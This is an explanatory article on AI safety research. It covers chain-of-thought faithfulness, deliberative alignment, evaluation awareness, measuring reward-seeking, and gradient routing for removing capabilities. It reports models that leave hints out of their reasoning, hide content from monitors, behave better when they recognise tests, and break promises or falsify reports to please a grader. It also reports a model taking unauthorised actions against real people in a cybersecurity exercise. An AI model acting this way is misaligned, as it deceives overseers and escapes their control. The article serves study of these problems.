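Developers of large language models can't yet guarantee that a model uses the mechanisms they intended, because the models have billions of weights and nobody can define the right answer to every request. Developers nevertheless train models to reason in writing so that people can see how they reached an answer, and teach them written principles to follow even when nobody is checking. Some researchers also try to confine a dangerous ability to one part of the network so that they can remove the ability later.

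### Reasoning written before the answer

A reasoning model writes text, often at length, before it answers. Developers hope that the model works out its answer partly by writing this text, so that anyone who reads it can learn how the model reached its answer. The model might instead compute the answer internally and produce text that only justifies it. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

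The text isn't a strict bottleneck, because the model still receives the question when it writes the answer and can work from that instead of the steps in between.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model answer again after they cut its reasoning short, inserted a mistake, reworded it, or replaced it with a row of dots. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from more computation before the answer.

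A model may give the same answer without its written reasoning because the question was easy. If removing the reasoning changes the answer, then the reasoning influences the answer, but it may still omit something that matters.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning omits things that influenced their answers. They asked a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switched to C, the hint had probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint. The team corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

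The team also used reinforcement learning to train models in six settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These results are strong evidence that the text doesn't list everything the answer depends on. They are weaker evidence about whether the model uses the text to work out its answer, because a model can follow a simple hint without any intermediate steps. The evaluation group METR made this objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps to decode, and models that used such a hint almost always wrote out the decoding steps. On this view, a developer can rely on the text when the task is too hard for the model to do without it.

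Fewer tasks now require a model to write out its steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. Earlier models solved problems estimated to take a strong student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take about 40, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-6 Astra may not need written steps for a problem that earlier models could solve only with them, so a developer who relied on a model needing those steps has to test this again.

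AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网 notes, this result applies only to models explicitly told to do this, and AISI gave no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes in its abstract that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

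Training can also make a model's written reasoning less useful as evidence of how it computes its answers. If a grader sees the reasoning and rewards what it approves of, the model may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without changing that computation. Anthropic put quite a lot of this kind of pressure on its models' reasoning, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report.

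### Teaching a model its principles

Many developers train a model on examples of good answers and leave it to infer the rules behind them. In deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), the model learns the text of the rules as well:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant rules, and reasons about how they apply.
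2. Another model selects the examples that follow the rules well.
3. The developers remove the rules from the requests and train the model on the selected reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that comply.

Designers intend the model to recall a principle and act on it. One alternative is that the model acts on the principle only when it thinks someone is checking.

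Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to tell these apart in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed considerably from the training examples, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

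However, the models often remarked in their reasoning that the situation was probably a test. The team therefore altered the reasoning to show more or less awareness of being tested. Covert actions became less common when the reasoning showed more awareness and more common when it showed less. The team concluded that this awareness might explain part of the improvement.

### When a model recognises the test

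Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is then

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

If the model recognises 96% of the tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise, the measured misbehaviour rate is 0.04 × 10% = 0.4%. A model that misbehaves 0.4% of the time everywhere would have the same measured rate. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 0.4% estimate more precise. If ordinary requests rarely look like tests, users would see a rate close to 10%.

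In a test by AISI, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI therefore had very few cases in which the model showed no suspicion, and those are the cases that would reveal whether it behaves differently when it doesn't suspect an evaluation. The figure doesn't show that the model would misbehave elsewhere, because a model can consider that it's being evaluated without changing its behavior.

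A developer can make tests more realistic, but a more capable model may recognise those too. The alternative is a test that stays valid even if the model recognises it.

### Giving the grader and the user opposite wishes

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it believes its grader rewards (reward-seeking). Normally both mechanisms lead to the same answers.

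The simplest test for reward-seeking is to state in the prompt what the grader will reward. A version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and it returned 4. The test sometimes works, but models can also recognize it. In the longer paper on the same study, Højmark and colleagues quote a model's reasoning that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. A developer who saw only the model's choice would have counted it as evidence against reward-seeking.

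The team therefore changed what the model believed before the test began:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a fictional world. In that world, the grader rewards one style of code and another party prefers the opposite style.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
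3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, with no mention of either preference, and counted how often each style appeared.

Let G be the grader, D the other party, f a style and ¬f its opposite. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f when G wants f and D wants ¬f − rate of f when G wants ¬f and D wants f

The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither choice was wrong. D, the party other than the grader, was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU law. The gap is near 100 percentage points for a model that follows the grader, near −100 for one that follows D, and near zero for one that ignores both.

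The documents include a second party, the user, whose preference is the opposite of the grader's. This rules out the possibility that a model copies the grader's preference because it assumes the user shares it. In early experiments with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar assumption. It read that EU law preferred a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

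### Checking the measure itself

The team first tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership, so they knew which party each should favour. On short Python tasks, every version's gaps favoured the party it was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over them. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader and the training did shift it towards the user. That is plausible, but it means a single gap is less reliable than a change in the gap between two versions of a model.

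Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks. For one of the styles, the grader gap averaged over the three other parties rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The researchers report that this matches Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

### Four stages of one training run

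The main experiment used four saved versions of o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that targeted only capability and included no safety training. The team trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. Copies of later versions sided more with the grader. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and EU law, the gap changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents, since that should have widened the other gaps too.

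The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The team doesn't know why, but the models may have recalled the documents less often on the two sets with mixed results.

A second experiment replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

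| Saved version of o3 | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The team usually measures gaps in log-odds, ln(rate ÷ (1 − rate)), because percentage-point gaps are compressed near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the gaps in the table are about 0.7 and 4.2, so the starting rates don't explain the increase. A similar difference appeared in a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

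In one run, the late version's reasoning included that the leadership would regard a broken promise as a serious failure, and that the grader would run tests that an honest answer would fail. The model made the promise and broke it, so at least in that run, it acted against what its developers wanted even though its reasoning had included what that was.

This is good evidence for a use claim about the late version, because the team changed the belief and the behaviour changed with it. The evidence that reinforcement learning causes reward-seeking is weaker, since all four versions came from one run. Another run might develop differently, as different Pythia runs did. The results also don't show how the released o3 behaves, because it went through safety training that these versions lacked.

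### What a transcript would have missed

An easier check is to read the models' reasoning for remarks about graders. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of the o3 versions made such remarks in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts included such an action without a remark.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also intervened on the internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model was using the representation, which probing alone could not have shown.

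The grader gap doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might pursue approval for its own sake, or to protect some other goal from changes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing only on reward would miss other motives that are about as plausible and carry different risks. Several of these motives could produce the same gap, so a developer who wants to rule them out needs further tests.

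### Would more varied training help?

More varied training examples may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that predicts what the grader rewards will score well on those too. Punishing a model for misbehaving in one setting may teach it only that graders there reward good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues see some early support for this in the 2025 stress tests, where alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

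One hypothesis is that more varied training favours reward-seeking. With a fixed amount of compute, more variety means fewer examples that reinforce any one narrow trick, while a general strategy like reward-seeking can be reinforced by every example.

A toy model illustrates how this could happen. *Physics of RL* sorts a model's attempts into those that seek reward and those that don't, and arrives at something similar to the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing populations. In its standard form, if p is the share of attempts that use a strategy, then

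dp/dt = p(1 − p) × (average reward with the strategy − average reward without it)

Under this equation, the log-odds of p rise at a constant rate equal to the difference in reward. If the difference is 0.1, a strategy used in 0.01% of attempts takes about 46 units of training to reach 1%, another 46 to reach 50%, and another 46 to reach 99%. A developer who tested the model during the first 46 units would probably not see the strategy.

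Suppose each unit of training in an environment raises the log-odds of a trick that works only there by 0.5, and raises the log-odds of a general strategy, working out what the grader wants, by 0.1. With a single environment, the trick's log-odds rise five times as fast. If the developer divides the same amount of training among 100 environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets only a hundredth of the training. Its log-odds then rise by 0.005 per unit of total training, while those of the general strategy still rise by 0.1, which is 20 times as fast.

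Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, so varied training doesn't by itself favour aiming for a high score from the grader instead. But when the two strategies conflict, training rewards whatever the grader scores highly. Varied training can therefore remove many narrow shortcuts and still leave the broad one of aiming for a high score. The o3 experiment doesn't test this hypothesis, because it compared stages of one training run rather than runs with different amounts of variety.

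### Putting a capability where developers can remove it

A developer may want a version of a model that lacks certain capabilities altogether, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. Ordinary training spreads knowledge through the network, so there is no obvious part to delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by choosing in advance which weights may learn from which examples.

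In ordinary training, each weight changes in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In the simplest version, for an example x,

change in weights = −η · m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x)

where η is the learning rate, ∇L(x) lists the gradients, m(x) is a list of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Suppose a network has one general weight and one removable weight, with gradients of 0.6 and 0.4 on a text about viruses, and η is 0.1. Without a mask, the weights change by −0.06 and −0.04. With the mask (0, 1), the general weight stays the same and only the removable one learns from the text. After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero.

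The method's obvious weakness is that it depends on labels. An unlabelled text about viruses trains the general weights as well. Cloud and colleagues found an effect that partly offsets this, which they call absorption. Once the removable part has learned a subject from labelled examples, it also tends to learn related unlabelled material, because the network already uses that part to predict such text.

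Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of labelling mistakes in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained small language models and tried to remove either one of two languages or the biology learned from Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, their version of gradient routing removed the target knowledge with less loss of other knowledge than either an earlier version or deleting the labelled texts before training.

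### Retraining as a test of removal

A low score after ablation doesn't show that the capability is gone. Deleting the removable part can disrupt a capability that is mostly stored elsewhere, and a little further training might then restore it.

To check whether deleting part of a model removed a capability, researchers can train the ablated model on the forbidden material alongside a matched control that had not seen it before. Suppose the control takes 1,000 steps to reach a given score on questions about viruses. If the ablated model takes 950, little of the capability remained outside the deleted part. If it takes 40, most of it remained, even if the model scored very low just after the deletion.

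Shilov and colleagues retrained their models to recover the deleted knowledge. The model trained with gradient routing needed seven times as many steps as one treated with RMU, a method meant to suppress knowledge after ordinary training. This is a substantial improvement, but RMU is easy to undo, so seven times as many steps may still not be many. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones.

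Filtering dangerous text out of the training data can have a lasting effect when the filter is accurate. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Gradient routing has the same limit, because deleting the part of a network that holds the knowledge leaves the model able to read. The requirement should therefore specify whether the model must only lack the knowledge or must also be unable to use it when a prompt supplies it.

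### Low risk, but for which reason?

Safe behaviour so far has at least two possible explanations. Alignment training may have given the model the intended mechanism, or the model may not be capable enough to do serious harm. The first explanation gives more reason to expect that a more capable model trained in the same way would also behave safely.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses these explanations in separate claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, and another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports the second claim with evidence including experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and tests of the finished models. The company rated the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up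 from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on alignment training or other safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk.

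This was an expert judgement, not an experiment. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR says the company made no redactions and the conclusions stayed the same. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed that the risk was low and gave limited capabilities as a reason, but warned that misaligned reasoning could go unseen in the evaluations.

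Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Newer models behaved better in later tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

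Developers can partly separate the explanations. To test for limited capability, they can openly instruct a model to attempt the harmful task in a sealed environment. If it tries and fails, it probably lacks the ability, unless it is failing on purpose. To test the effect of training, they can compare saved versions from before and after the alignment stage that are about equally capable and equally aware of being tested. Without this comparison, a good score on an alignment benchmark is hard to interpret. Cotra (2026) makes the same complaint about companies' published benchmarks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, since training may have taught the models to game them.

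### Checking again after further training

Each of these results can become outdated as models change. An early version of o3 had a grader gap of 16 points on the promise task, and after further training the gap was 78. A developer who had tested only the early version could have concluded that what the grader would reward made little difference to the model's behavior. Retraining can also restore a capability that a developer removed, and a model that once needed its written reasoning may later do the same work without it. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

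Testing only the finished model isn't enough either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that companies often use a model internally long before releasing it, and that some recent incidents happened then. Højmark and colleagues also recommend testing for reward-seeking during training, because they expect it to grow as companies scale up reinforcement learning and it may be hard to train away.

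A developer who repeats a test should also remeasure how often the model recognises it as a test. Suppose an early version misbehaves in 10% of the cases it doesn't recognise as tests and never in the others. If it recognises half of them, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 5%. Further safety training leaves the 10% unchanged but raises the share of cases the model recognises to 96%. The measured rate falls to 0.4%, and the developer could easily conclude that the training had made the model less inclined to misbehave.
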